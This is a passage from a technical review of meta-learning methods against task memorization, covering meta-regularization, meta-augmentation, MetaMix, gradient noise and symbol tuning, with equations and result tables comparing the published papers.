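A robot dataset may have few distinct instructions, each tied to a recognizable scene, so K is small. A may be large, because the policy has to learn how words refer to objects and movements. In the sine-wave experiment, the method is short, so a modest number of tasks could be enough to favor it over memorization. A also depends on what the network has already learned. A VLA usually starts from a model trained on language from other data, but Xu and colleagues point out that the part that generates its movements starts from random weights. That part still has to learn how to use the language.

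Work on transformers supports the idea that memorization becomes more complex as tasks are added. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of tasks. In one setting, each task was a linear function, and the network received some inputs and outputs before predicting the next output. They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The *memorizing predictor* is restricted to the functions in the training set, while the *generalizing predictor* allows for any function from the distribution that produced them. They estimated each predictor's complexity as the smallest size to which they could compress its code and data. The memorizing predictor's complexity grows with the number of training tasks because it has to include a list of them all.

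They then modelled the network's preference between the predictors as

log-odds of memorizing = c · Nᵖ · ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants c and p, and a third inside ΔK, come from fitting the equation to the networks' predictions. Since p is below 1, the evidence for memorizing builds up more and more slowly. Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalizes. Later, the lower loss can outweigh the penalty, and the network begins to memorize. With more tasks, this switch takes longer, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorized more, which the fitted equation captured as a smaller penalty for complexity. With only three fitted constants, the model matched the networks closely: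 in linear regression, the mean R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

On this account, networks can end up memorizing because it fits the training tasks better, even though it is the more complex solution. That agrees with the low training loss of the orientation runs that memorized, and with the rise and fall in accuracy that Pan and colleagues saw. It would also explain why early stopping could help on Omniglot. More recent work also ties the outcome to the number of tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test loss rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that above some number of tasks, a network never starts to memorize, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorization even with many tasks.

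The memorizing predictor in the transformer results is not always a case of task memorization. In linear regression, it still uses the context to infer which of the stored functions produced the examples. The classification setting is closer to task memorization, since each item has a permanent label that the network can retrieve from the query.

The account also fits robots less well. In the *LangForce* comparison, the policy without instructions had the higher training loss, so a better fit to the training data cannot explain why a policy would ignore its instructions. The explanation there has to be that instructions are harder to learn from than images, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues propose. The number of tasks can explain why the two sides disagree about simplicity, but ignoring the context may have different causes in the two fields.

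If memorization requires more information in the weights, weight decay should discourage it by penalizing large weights. The orientation results are inconclusive, because weight decay reduced the CNP's error somewhat but MAML did better without it. Weight decay is also only an indirect test, since large weights do not necessarily store a lot of information and the penalty can stop a network from learning the skills that every task needs.

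### Failure on new tasks

How badly a network fails depends on how often it needs the context after training. The policy in the worked example succeeded in 97.5% of its training episodes. If every scene after training allowed two equally likely goals, it would succeed in only 50% of them. It might still do well in a new scene with only one sensible goal, by inferring the goal from the scene.

MAML can start to use the context to a limited extent once it becomes necessary, as the sine-wave experiment showed, but a CNP cannot. If its decoder ignores the summary of the support set during training, changes to the summary have no effect on the loss, so the encoder gets no signal for learning to produce a useful summary, and the decoder doesn't learn to use one.

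Training data with some ambiguity can prevent complete memorization without preparing the network for new tasks. In the worked example, a policy trained for long enough might learn to follow its goal in the ambiguous 5% of scenes. If the goals there were always "open the drawer" and "pick up the cup", it could do this by learning to tell those two instructions apart, which would give it no practice in using an instruction to find a kettle.

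## Limiting what the network can store about its training tasks

A network that has memorized its training tasks answers from the query and its own weights. *Meta-regularization*, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalizes the information that these sources supply. This pushes the network to take the missing information from the support set.

A more direct remedy would be to maximize I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ), which is zero under complete memorization. But computing it requires averaging the network's predictions for a query over every support set that could accompany it, which is intractable. Yin and colleagues instead restrict the information that predictions can draw from sources other than the support set. Their penalty has two versions, one on activations, the values that the network computes from a query, and one on weights.

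### A noisy bottleneck for the query

In the activation version, an encoder converts the query x* into a mean and a variance for each of several numbers. The network draws a random code z* from the normal distribution with those means and variances, and its later layers receive z* in place of x*. Training minimizes

query error + β · KL( q(z* | x*) ‖ N(0, I) )

averaged over queries and tasks. Here q(z* | x*) is the distribution of the code for a given query, N(0, I) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if every query produces the same pure noise. It grows as the codes for different queries become easier to tell apart, and its average is an upper limit on the information that z* carries about x*.

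Yin and colleagues justify the penalty with a chain of inequalities, in which the weights are fixed throughout:

I(ŷ*; D | z*) ≥ I(x*; ŷ* | z*) ≥ I(x*; ŷ*) − I(x*; z*) ≥ I(x*; ŷ*) − average KL

The left side is the influence of the support set on the prediction, given the code. The first inequality holds because the query is related to the prediction only through the code and through the support set, which comes from the same task. Given the code, only the support set still connects them. The second inequality holds because the code can account for at most I(x*; z*) of the dependence between query and prediction. So if the prediction depends strongly on the query while the KL term stays small, the support set must have some influence on the prediction. Yin and colleagues minimize the training error instead of maximizing I(x*; ŷ*) directly, reasoning that accurate predictions have to depend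 on the query.

On the sine waves, the activation penalty lowered MAML's error from 0.46 to 0.17 in one test setting and from 0.13 to 0.07 in the other. The CNP's error fell from about 0.9 in both settings to 0.10 and 0.09. But in the orientation experiment, the penalty sometimes failed to prevent memorization, depending on the learning rate.

Yin and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck can carry just the final answer. The penalty limits only the information in the encoder's output, not the computation that produces it. An encoder that has stored every training object's reference pose can compute the angle and put only that in z*. Then z* carries about as much information about the query as the prediction does, so I(x*; ŷ*) − I(x*; z*) is close to zero and the inequality no longer guarantees that the prediction depends on the support set.

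The finished answer also takes few bits to transmit, since recording an angle to the nearest hundredth of a turn takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A network that uses its support set also needs an angle in z*, measured from some common direction, so the penalty gives it little or no advantage over a memorizing network. This explanation is a hypothesis, and it does not account for why the same penalty worked on the sine waves, where the answer is also a single number.

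### A price on stored information

An answer may take only a few bits to transmit, but a function that produces the right answer for 50 different objects takes many more to store. The weight version of meta-regularization therefore penalizes the stored function. Each penalized weight becomes a normal distribution with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the network draws a fresh value from it whenever it runs. The penalty is the KL divergence between these distributions and a standard normal. For a single weight, it works out to

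KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing, and it stores nothing, because its value is random each time. A weight with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a fairly definite value and costs 2.3 nats. Added up, the cost is an upper limit, on average, on the information that these weights hold about the training tasks' support sets and answers, beyond what the queries reveal.

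The penalty does not cover the whole network. Let θ now stand for the encoder's weights alone, and w for all the others. Only θ carries a penalty. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw θ from its current distributions.
2. For each task in a batch, encode the support images and the queries with θ.
3. Adapt to the task. In MAML, take gradient steps on w using the encoded support set. In a CNP, combine each encoded support image with its label and average the results into the vector r.
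4. Predict the answers to the encoded queries, with the adapted weights w′ in MAML, or with w and r in a CNP.
5. Update w to reduce the query error, and update the means and standard deviations of θ to reduce the query error plus β · KL.

At test time, the procedure draws θ several times and averages the predictions.

Yin and colleagues do not penalize w because a network may need a complicated procedure to learn from a support set, and a penalty on every weight would also restrict that procedure. They want to limit only how well the network can answer without the support set. The division is imperfect, since w could store reference poses if the encoder's output identified the object in view. Such memorization did not occur on Omniglot. With the penalty, pre-update accuracy on 20-way, 1-shot training tasks was 5.0%, the same as guessing, while accuracy after adaptation was close to 100%.

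The sine wave experiment shows the penalty's effect more directly. Yin and colleagues plotted the trained input weights, and those connected to the amplitude label were close to zero in both MAML and the CNP. The networks no longer used the label and had to infer the amplitude from the support points. Their errors were about the same as with the activation penalty.

### Results on new tasks

The weight version also worked in the orientation experiment at every learning rate Yin and colleagues tried, and they used it for all their later tests. The first two rows of the table show mean squared error on new objects, so lower is better. The other rows show accuracy on new classes after training with fixed labels.

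| Test | No penalty | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation, MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Orientation, CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Omniglot, 20-way, 1-shot | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20-way, 5-shot | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| MiniImageNet, 5-way, 1-shot | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| MiniImageNet, 5-way, 5-shot | 41.6% | 53.8% |

The 1-shot Omniglot result is the most convincing, because the unpenalized network had clearly memorized its tasks and the penalized one had not. The orientation errors are much lower than before but still large. If ten units make a full turn, an error of 2.26 means a typical miss of about 54 degrees. On 1-shot MiniImageNet, a nearest-neighbour method scored 41.1%, so most of the gain there only brings the network up to the accuracy of a simple alternative.

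Weight decay and Bayes-by-Backprop helped the CNP far less, and its orientation error stayed above 6.8 with either. Bayes-by-Backprop also penalizes stored information, but Yin and colleagues applied it to all the weights, so the difference suggests that it matters which part of the network the penalty covers. They also trained one network on all the objects together and fine-tuned it on each new one. Its error was 7.33, or 6.16 with weight decay.

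### Choosing the strength of the penalty

If β is too small, the network still memorizes. If it is too large, the weights cannot store even the skills that every task needs, such as recognizing how an object has turned. The orientation error is therefore high when β is very small or very large, and low in between. The memorizing runs in that experiment had lower training loss, so β has to be large enough for the penalty on stored information to cancel this advantage.

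Yin and colleagues chose β by testing powers of ten from 10⁻⁶ to 1 on held-out tasks. If they had tested on new images of the training objects instead, a very small β would have appeared best, because a memorizing network does well on those images.

With the weight penalty, runs with lower training loss also had lower error on new objects, the reverse of what happened with the activation penalty. A researcher could therefore find a good run by choosing the one with the lowest training loss. The penalty also seems to do little harm where it isn't needed. On standard 20-way Omniglot tasks with shuffled labels, a small β slightly improved MAML's accuracy.

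### What the generalization bound guarantees

Yin and colleagues support the weight penalty with a theorem of the *PAC-Bayes* type, which limits a learner's error on new data in terms of its training error and the information in its weights. Suppose there are n training tasks with m queries each, and the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

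error on new tasks ≤ training error + ( √(1/(2(m − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1))) ) · √( KL + ln(n(m + 1)/δ) )

The two terms in the first bracket reflect the small number of queries per task and the small number of training tasks. KL is the same divergence as in the penalty. The bound gets tighter as the weights store less.

The orientation experiment had 50 training objects and 15 queries per task. With δ = 0.05 and a KL of zero, the added term is

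(0.189 + 0.101) · √9.68 ≈ 0.90

Even with no training error and a KL of zero, the bound would therefore guarantee only that the network's error is below 0.90, on a scale that ends at 1. A KL of zero is unattainable in practice, because every penalized weight would have to be pure noise. Once the KL exceeds 2.2 nats, the bound passes 1 and guarantees nothing. The single weight in the earlier example, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, contributes 2.3 nats by itself.

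More training objects would not help much. With 15 queries per task and zero KL, the added term is at least about 0.75 for any number of tasks, because the logarithm grows with n while the term for the number of queries stays the same. More queries would help somewhat. The experimenters had 100 images of each object and used 15 for the support set. Using the other 85 as queries would reduce the added term to 0.60.

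The theorem also assumes that everything learned from the training tasks is in the weights with a KL penalty, whereas the algorithm trains w without one.

The bound also does not give a usable value for β. Yin and colleagues recover their training objective by replacing the square root with a linear function of KL, whose slope is β. For the orientation experiment, this β is about 0.047, but Rajendran and colleagues used 0.001 when they repeated the experiment. These values are not strictly comparable, because the theorem's loss is bounded and the training loss is not, but the gap is another reason to choose β by experiment.

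The bound gives a reason to try limiting the information the network stores, but an upper limit of 0.90 is compatible with almost any result, including complete memorization. Yin and colleagues take the bound as a sign that the penalty improves performance on new tasks, but the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

### How much of the gain is due to the penalty

The main objection to those experiments is that the MAML baseline in the orientation test was poorly tuned. The reported improvement, from 5.39 to 2.26, is relative to a network trained with weight decay. Rajendran and colleagues removed the weight decay and got 3.74. Against that baseline, the improvement is 1.48 instead of 3.13, so about half of the original gain came from the poor tuning.

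Rajendran and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the figure of 2.26, though the 2.41 they got for meta-regularized MAML is close. They used the published code and settings that Yin's team had suggested by email, and suspected that some other setting, such as a learning rate, was wrong.

Random weights alone may account for most of the method's reduction in error from 3.74 to 2.41. When Rajendran and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the penalty on stored information but still draws the encoder's weights at random, the average error was 2.8. However, the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.73, compared with 0.04 with the penalty. Perhaps the random weights often prevent memorization and the penalty makes the outcome reliable. The researchers' best model had no penalty and combined random weights with noise added to the labels.

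The objection does not apply to the other results. Weight decay improved the CNP, so it cannot explain why the CNP had high error without meta-regularization. On 1-shot Omniglot, pre-update accuracy was 99.2%, which would be expected if the network had memorized the training tasks, but not if weight decay had kept it from fitting its training data.

In *What Matters For Meta-Learning Vision Regression Tasks?*, Gao, Ziesche and colleagues (2022) independently tested the penalty on the same 65 objects. It did not help MAML, whose error was 1.69 without the penalty and 1.90 with it. It reduced the standard CNP's error from 5.28 to 2.96, much as Yin and colleagues had reported. Three teams have now measured MAML without meta-regularization on these objects, and their errors of 5.39, 3.74 and 1.69 differ by more than the gain attributed to the penalty.

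Gao and colleagues blame the test. They think fifty training objects are too few to rank the methods. The squared error also ignores that angles wrap around. If the true angle is 0°, a prediction of 359° counts as a worse mistake than a prediction of 180°, although it is only 1° off.

They built a larger version with 1,350 training objects from 27 categories and an error measure that accounts for the wrap-around. On new objects from familiar categories, the penalty reduced MAML's error from 25.3° to 13.2°, though each figure comes from a single run. It reduced the error from 15.0° to 12.7° for a CNP that summarizes the support set by taking the maximum in each position instead of the average. The most accurate network was a CNP with *cross-attention*, which gives more weight to the support images that most resemble the query. The penalty made little difference to this network, whose error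 was 8.2° without it and 8.9° with it.

Gao and colleagues conclude that meta-regularization causes underfitting, meaning that the network can no longer learn enough from its training data. Their evidence is that adding the penalty to random changes in the images and labels raised the cross-attention network's error from 5.8° to 8.3° and the other CNP's from 7.7° to 10.5°. On a harder test with rotation in two directions and photographic backgrounds, the penalty raised the error by about half. MAML is an exception to their conclusion, because adding the penalty to the same random changes lowered its error from 18.0° to 13.5°.

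They also report that β needed extensive tuning. They settled on 10⁻⁴ for the small collection and 10⁻⁷ for the larger ones. A smaller β for the larger collections makes sense if a larger and more varied set of objects is harder to memorize, since the network then needs a weaker penalty and can make better use of its storage. Because the two values differ a thousandfold, a β tuned on one dataset may be useless on another.

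### Forcing the adapted networks apart

Meta-regularization acts on the support set's competitors. Pan and colleagues penalize the symptom itself. They add a term to the loss that rewards distance between the network's summaries of different support sets, which memorization makes nearly identical. For a memory-augmented network, the simplest version is

loss = query error − λ · Σ dist(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where hᵢ is the summary of task i's support set, dist is the ordinary straight-line distance, the sum runs over pairs of tasks, and λ sets the strength.

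The summaries of two tasks need to be pushed apart more when the tasks have similar images. One refined version therefore divides the distance between the summaries by the distance between the encoded images. Another sets a target η for this ratio, so the designer can choose how much the support set should matter instead of maximizing its influence. For MAML, which has no summaries, Pan and colleagues compare the weights that result from adapting to each task.

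They report that accuracy rose by about 36% on Omniglot with fixed labels, both for the memory-augmented network on 5-way, 1-shot tasks and for MAML on 20-way, 1-shot tasks. Even if the 36% is in percentage points, the gain for MAML is less than half of the 75.5 points that Yin and colleagues' penalty added in a similar test.

One weakness is that the term measures the distance between summaries but not their content. Two support sets contain different images, so a network can keep their summaries apart by encoding only the images' appearance and ignoring their labels. This would satisfy the term, but the network still could not learn a new pairing of images and labels. MAML is less prone to this problem because its gradient steps depend on the labels.

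Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens*, instead add a penalty that makes the network behave similarly after adapting to similar tasks. They estimate how closely the tasks in a batch are related, then penalize differences between the adapted models in proportion to how related their tasks are. They argue that related tasks share useful features, so a classifier for one can benefit from the features that matter for the other.

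The two ideas conflict less than they seem to, because the refined version of Pan and colleagues' term also accounts for how similar the tasks are. But they address different failures. Wang, Qiang and colleagues argue that a single gradient step is too little for complex tasks and too much for simple ones. In a small experiment with MAML, they saw underfitting on the most complex set of MiniImageNet tasks and overfitting on the simplest. Their penalty would not obviously discourage task memorization, because a network that ignores its support sets hardly changes when it adapts, so its adapted models are already alike.

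### Removing weights and adding noise

Another approach is to remove some of what the network has stored, so that it has to adapt. In *meta-gradient augmentation*, which Wang, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, training removes some of the starting weights before the network adapts to a task's support set. It does this to several copies of the network for each task, then updates the starting weights using the gradients from the copies' query errors along with the usual gradient.

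To decide which weights to remove, the method scores each weight θⱼ by

score = (∂L/∂θⱼ) · θⱼ

where L is the error on the task's queries. This approximates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. Pruning normally removes the weights that matter least, in order to make a network smaller without making it worse. Here the weights with the largest scores go, on the theory that they carry the most memorized information.

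A high score does not necessarily mean that a weight stores memorized answers, though, since a weight that helps to detect edges in every image would also score highly. Wang, Sun and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the choice of weights matters less than removing some weights at all. On 5-way, 1-shot tasks with photographs of birds, a mid-sized network trained with a simplified form of MAML reached 68.1% accuracy. Removing random weights raised this to 71.2%, and removing the high-scoring ones instead raised it to 72.1%. Yin and colleagues' penalty gave 69.5%. The network already did well on new species without any of these remedies, so there was probably little task memorization to remove, and the gains may come from reducing learner overfitting.

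They did look for memorization separately, in tasks with fixed labels. They describe the 28% accuracy before adaptation as severe memorization, but it is only modestly above the 20% expected from guessing and far below the 99% that Yin and colleagues saw on MiniImageNet. They also argue that shuffled labels solve the problem only briefly, because accuracy jumps after one gradient step and then stays flat, as if the network had recovered its memories. A simpler explanation is that MAML trains its starting weights so that one or a few steps are enough, so a sharp rise after the first step is expected when it works.

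Like Yin and colleagues, they offer a PAC-Bayes bound. Pruning a fraction ρ of the weights multiplies one part of the bound by 1 − ρ. The effect on the bound is small because the method removes few weights, and accuracy declined as the maximum fraction rose from 2% to 20%. Training with three damaged copies per task takes about three times as long as ordinary training, although a lighter version that learns only from the copy with the highest error takes about the same time as ordinary training.

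Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma (2024), in *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting*, propose a simpler remedy, which is to add random noise to MAML's gradients. They reason that the memorizing solution is the lowest minimum of the training loss, and that noise can move the network to a different minimum. On 20-way, 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, they report 82.36% accuracy, nearly the same as meta-regularization. The gain was much smaller on 1-shot MiniImageNet, where accuracy rose from 26.3% to about 32%, while meta-regularization reached 43.6%.

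The Omniglot result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The noise had a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁷, which is close to the rounding error of standard 32-bit arithmetic for a weight near 1. Random batches of tasks already perturb the gradient far more than that, and they did not stop MAML from memorizing. Gogoi and colleagues also list exactly 82.36% whether they add the noise to the adaptation step, to the update of the starting weights, or to both. The same figure appears three more times in their results for a dataset of objects held in a robot's claw, although their text gives an accuracy of 73.1% for that dataset.

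## Altering labels so that tasks conflict

Meta-regularization limits what the network can store and leaves the training data alone. *Meta-augmentation*, which Rajendran and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the data so that stored answers stop being correct. Each time a task comes up in training, the experimenter draws a random key ε and uses it to alter every label in the task:

y′ = g(ε, y)

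The support set and the query share the key. In the orientation test, the key can be a number added to every angle. If it is a quarter turn, all 15 support labels and the correct answer for the query shift by a quarter turn. The shift is different the next time the same object appears, so the query image alone no longer determines the answer. The network can find the shift only by comparing the support images with their labels. If the support set and the query had separate keys, the support set would reveal nothing about the query's shift, and the alteration would only add noise.

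Ordinary data augmentation rotates or crops an image and keeps the label, which gives the network more examples of the same task. This does not make tasks conflict, because each class still has the same label.

### How much the support set has to supply

Let X be the query, Y its original label and Y′ its altered label. Rajendran and colleagues prove that

H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε)

on two conditions. The key must be independent of the data, and the map from (ε, x, y) to (x, y′) must be one-to-one, so that anyone who sees the query and its altered label can work out both the key and the original label. The proof is short. Under these conditions, each pair (x, y′) has the same probability as the one triple that produces it, which is p(ε) · p(x, y). Taking logarithms and averaging gives H(X, Y′) = H(ε) + H(X, Y), and subtracting H(X) from both sides gives the theorem.

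Suppose the key is one of four equally likely offsets, which gives it an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every image has exactly one correct angle, H(Y | X) is zero. The difference between the altered and original angles reveals the offset, so the condition holds and H(Y′ | X) is 2 bits. A network that ignores the support set can then be right at most a quarter of the time.

Permuting five class labels does not meet the one-to-one condition. Dogs get the label 3 in 24 of the 5! = 120 permutations, so seeing a dog with that label does not reveal which permutation is in use. The key has log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, but a single query has only five possible answers, so its uncertainty cannot exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The full 6.9 bits matter only if the network has to label one query from each of the five classes, since those five labels together determine the permutation. Rajendran and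 colleagues give a separate reason for shuffling, which is that it makes every label equally likely for any query.

The theorem describes the data, so it does not guarantee that the network will learn anything useful from its support sets. With four offsets, a network could store the reference pose of every training object and use the support set only to pick the offset. It would then get no practice in finding the pose of an unfamiliar object.

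### Conflict and variety

The standard way of building few-shot tasks shuffles the labels and also draws a new set of classes each time. An improvement could therefore come from the conflict between labels or from the greater variety of class combinations. Rajendran and colleagues separated the two with three versions of 5-way, 1-shot MiniImageNet:

- With fixed labels, the 12 groups of five classes and their labels never changed, so there are 12 tasks.
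- With shuffling inside the groups, the groups stayed the same but the labels changed. Each group has 120 possible labellings, so there are 1,440 tasks.
- With remixed groups, any five classes could appear together in any order, which makes about 915 million tasks.

They ran the same comparison on Omniglot and on a small set of photographs of objects in a robot's claw, where the network had to tell whether an object was correctly oriented. The table gives accuracy on new classes.

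| Test | Fixed labels | Shuffled inside groups | Groups remixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| MiniImageNet, prototypical network | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| MiniImageNet, matching network | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| Robot claw, 2-way, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

For MAML, conflicting labels account for 12.5 of the 15.8 points gained on MiniImageNet and 7.3 of the 10.6 gained on the claw photographs. MAML had almost nothing to gain on Omniglot because it already used its support sets there.

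The comparison lacks a version with remixed groups and no conflict. Yin and colleagues' fixed-label test is close to one, because each class had a permanent label but could appear alongside many different classes. MAML reached only 26.3% in that test. The two teams used different training procedures, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that variety in the groups helps MAML much without conflict.

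Prototypical and matching networks gain nothing from the first shuffle because they take their labels from the support set. A *prototypical network* converts images into vectors, averages the support vectors of each class, and gives the query the label of the nearest average. A *matching network* compares the query with each support image and weights the images' labels by similarity. In both, the trained weights only determine which images count as similar. If "dog" changes from label 0 to label 3, the prediction changes with it, so the error and gradient stay the same and the shuffle doesn't affect training.

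These networks cannot memorize which label belongs to a class, yet they also do badly with fixed groups, so learner overfitting is the more likely cause. If dogs and wolves are never in the same group, training does not reward the network for telling them apart. Remixing the groups trains the network to make such distinctions, and accuracy rises by 4.7 and 6.0 points. Learner overfitting probably also causes some of MAML's difficulty with fixed groups, and shuffling the labels would not remove that part.

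### Adding noise to angles

Angles cannot be shuffled like class labels, so Rajendran and colleagues added offsets to them. Without weight decay, which had raised MAML's error, using four offsets reduced its orientation error from 3.74 to 2.34, about the same as the 2.41 they measured with meta-regularization. With weight decay, the error fell only from 5.39 to 4.99.

When they drew the offset from a continuous range, the gap between training and test error shrank, but the network no longer fitted its training data well. They suspect that the gradients became too noisy. Plain MAML did best with two offsets and meta-regularized MAML with four, and the error rose when either was given more. Doubling the number of offsets adds one bit that the support set must supply, so the designer has to choose a number of bits that the network can handle, much as meta-regularization requires choosing β.

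They also tested sine waves by dividing the horizontal axis into ten separate intervals and giving each interval its own wave. The position on the axis therefore revealed the task, and a single curve could fit all ten waves. Adding one random number between −1 and 1 to every height in a task made MAML adapt faster and more accurately.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021) object in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* that learning a constant shift is "as easy as modifying a bias". A bias is a number that a network adds to its output regardless of the input. Suppose a network has memorized every training angle, and the key then adds ε to all the labels. Its predictions on the support set are all too low by ε. If b is the output bias, initially zero, the squared error on the support set is (b − ε)², and its gradient at b = 0 is −2ε. One gradient step of size 0.5 sets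 b to exactly ε. The network has solved the altered task by changing one number, and the angles it memorized are as useful as before.

How damaging this is depends on how tasks differ. In the orientation test, changing an object's reference pose also adds a constant to every angle, apart from the wrap-around at a full turn. A network that can estimate an object's direction from the image and then correct a bias has therefore learned much of what a new task requires. If tasks differ in more than a constant, practice in correcting a bias helps less.

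Yao and colleagues propose two criteria for a good alteration. It should make the network's predictions depend more on the support set, and the altered queries should carry information about the starting weights that the original queries lack. They prove that a constant shift meets the first criterion but fails the second, because the altered labels add only information about the shift ε, which is independent of the weights. By the same reasoning, label shuffling would also fail the second criterion, since it adds only information about the permutation. Yet shuffling raised MAML's MiniImageNet accuracy by 12.5 points, so failing the second criterion does not show that an alteration is ineffective against memorization. The criterion does reflect a real limit, since altered labels add no new images.

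### MetaMix and Channel Shuffle

Yao and colleagues' own method, *MetaMix*, blends support examples with queries. MAML first adapts to the support set as usual. The training error then comes from mixed examples instead of the queries themselves:

x_mix = λ · x_support + (1 − λ) · x_query

y_mix = λ · y_support + (1 − λ) · y_query

If the support angle is 2, the query angle is 6 and λ is 0.25, the correct answer for the blend is 5. The method draws λ at random for each example. It also blends activations at a randomly chosen layer of the network, so it does not always mix raw pixels.

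*Channel Shuffle*, an addition for classification, modifies channels, the feature maps that a layer computes from an image. For each class in a task, it replaces a random minority of channels with those of another class and keeps the label. The replacement is the same in the support set and the queries, so the task stays consistent, but the class now has a combination of features that the network has not stored.

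They tested the methods on orientation, on image classification with fixed labels, and on predicting the activity of drug compounds. In the drug test, each of 4,276 tasks is an assay for one protein, and the score is R², the squared correlation between predicted and measured activity. The table shows the average R² over four random choices of test assays. The drug results use ANIL, a version of MAML that adapts only the last layer.

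| Test | No remedy | Meta-regularization | Label noise | MetaMix | MetaMix and Channel Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation, error | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.15 | 2.00 | – |
| Drug activity, R² | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.32 | – |
| Omniglot, 20-way, 1-shot | 87.4% | 89.3% | – | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| MiniImageNet, 5-way, 1-shot | 32.9% | 35.0% | – | 38.5% | 39.3% |
| MiniImageNet, 5-way, 5-shot | 52.0% | 54.4% | – | 57.6% | 59.0% |

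Label noise achieves almost two thirds of MetaMix's improvement on orientation, where their confidence intervals overlap, but less than a third on drug activity. This fits the point about biases, since assays for different proteins differ by more than a constant. On drug activity, MetaMix combined with a more stable version of ANIL reached 0.38 on average and beat a specialized method from the pharmaceutical field in all four splits, though narrowly in one.

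It is less clear that the gains come from reducing memorization. Without any remedy, MAML scored 87.4% on Omniglot with fixed labels in Yao and colleagues' test, but 7.8% in a similar test by Yin and colleagues. A network that scores 87.4% on unfamiliar characters is already using its support sets. Mixing queries with each other raised that score to 90.7%, most of MetaMix's gain, but produced less than a third of the gain on 1-shot MiniImageNet.

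MetaMix also doesn't create conflict the way shuffling does. If every class has a permanent label, a network can store the labels and predict the blend of two stored labels for a blend of two images. Yao and colleagues show that mixing increases the support set's influence by H(ŷ | x, θ) for the support images, which is the uncertainty of the network's predictions before it adapts. They argue that this term is hardly ever zero, but it is zero for a network that has completely memorized its training tasks, so their formula gives no increase in that case. They also show that, for a two-layer network, MetaMix acts approximately like a penalty on the last layer's weights, and a penalty can improve generalization whether or not the network was memorizing.

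### When a label's meaning matters

Labels are easiest to alter when they are arbitrary, like the numbers in a few-shot image task. Wang, Sun and colleagues object that most ways of making tasks conflict were designed for classification and are hard to extend. In the prescription example, swapping the names of two drugs in both a patient's history and the correct answer would force the network to use the history. But it would also teach the network that symptoms are weak evidence of which drug is suitable, when for real patients they are strong evidence. Adding a constant to every dose would leave the drugs' names unchanged but might teach the network that a patient can need a negative or lethal dose.

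In the terms of the theorem, the key adds uncertainty that does not exist after training. The unaltered labels have a stable relation to the queries, but training on shuffled labels does not teach the network that relation. One compromise is to alter the labels in only some of the training tasks. Experiments on language models have measured most directly how much discarding a label's meaning hurts performance.

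### Arbitrary labels in language models

When a prompt asks a language model to judge film reviews, the instruction and the labels "positive" and "negative" each reveal the task, so the labelled examples are redundant. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, removed the instruction and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar". They describe the method as label augmentation similar to that of Rajendran and colleagues.

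The researchers took versions of Google's Flan-PaLM, a model already trained to follow instructions, and trained them further on 22 classification datasets. For each prompt, they drew labels from about 30,000 integers, words and letter combinations. Specifying two labels and their meanings takes almost 30 bits, but the examples in the prompt show which two are in use, so only 1 bit is left to determine, which is which label means "positive". Using so many symbols is also meant to stop the model from memorizing their meanings. If "foo" meant "positive" in every prompt, the model could learn it as a new word and ignore the examples again.

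The tests used 11 other datasets, four examples per class, and symbols that had not appeared in training. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 42.4%.

| Model | Natural labels, instruction | Arbitrary labels, instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
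| 62B | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540B | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

Before symbol tuning, the smallest model did no better than guessing when the labels had no meaning, even with an instruction. Symbol tuning improved all the models on arbitrary labels but made the smallest one worse on natural labels. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model overfitted to the new training data, which overrode its prior knowledge. Training on only one or two datasets also reduced accuracy with natural labels, and results generally improved with more datasets. Conflict between tasks was therefore not enough here either, because the variety of datasets also mattered.

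The tests also included reversed labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative". The instruction-tuned models mostly kept answering according to the words' usual meaning and scored far below chance. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 to 34 points, although the training data contained no reversed labels. Average accuracy was still not significantly above guessing, so the models depended less on the usual meaning but did not reliably follow the new one. A small share of symbol-tuning data in the mixture was enough to improve most of the other results, while performance on reversed labels kept rising as the share grew.

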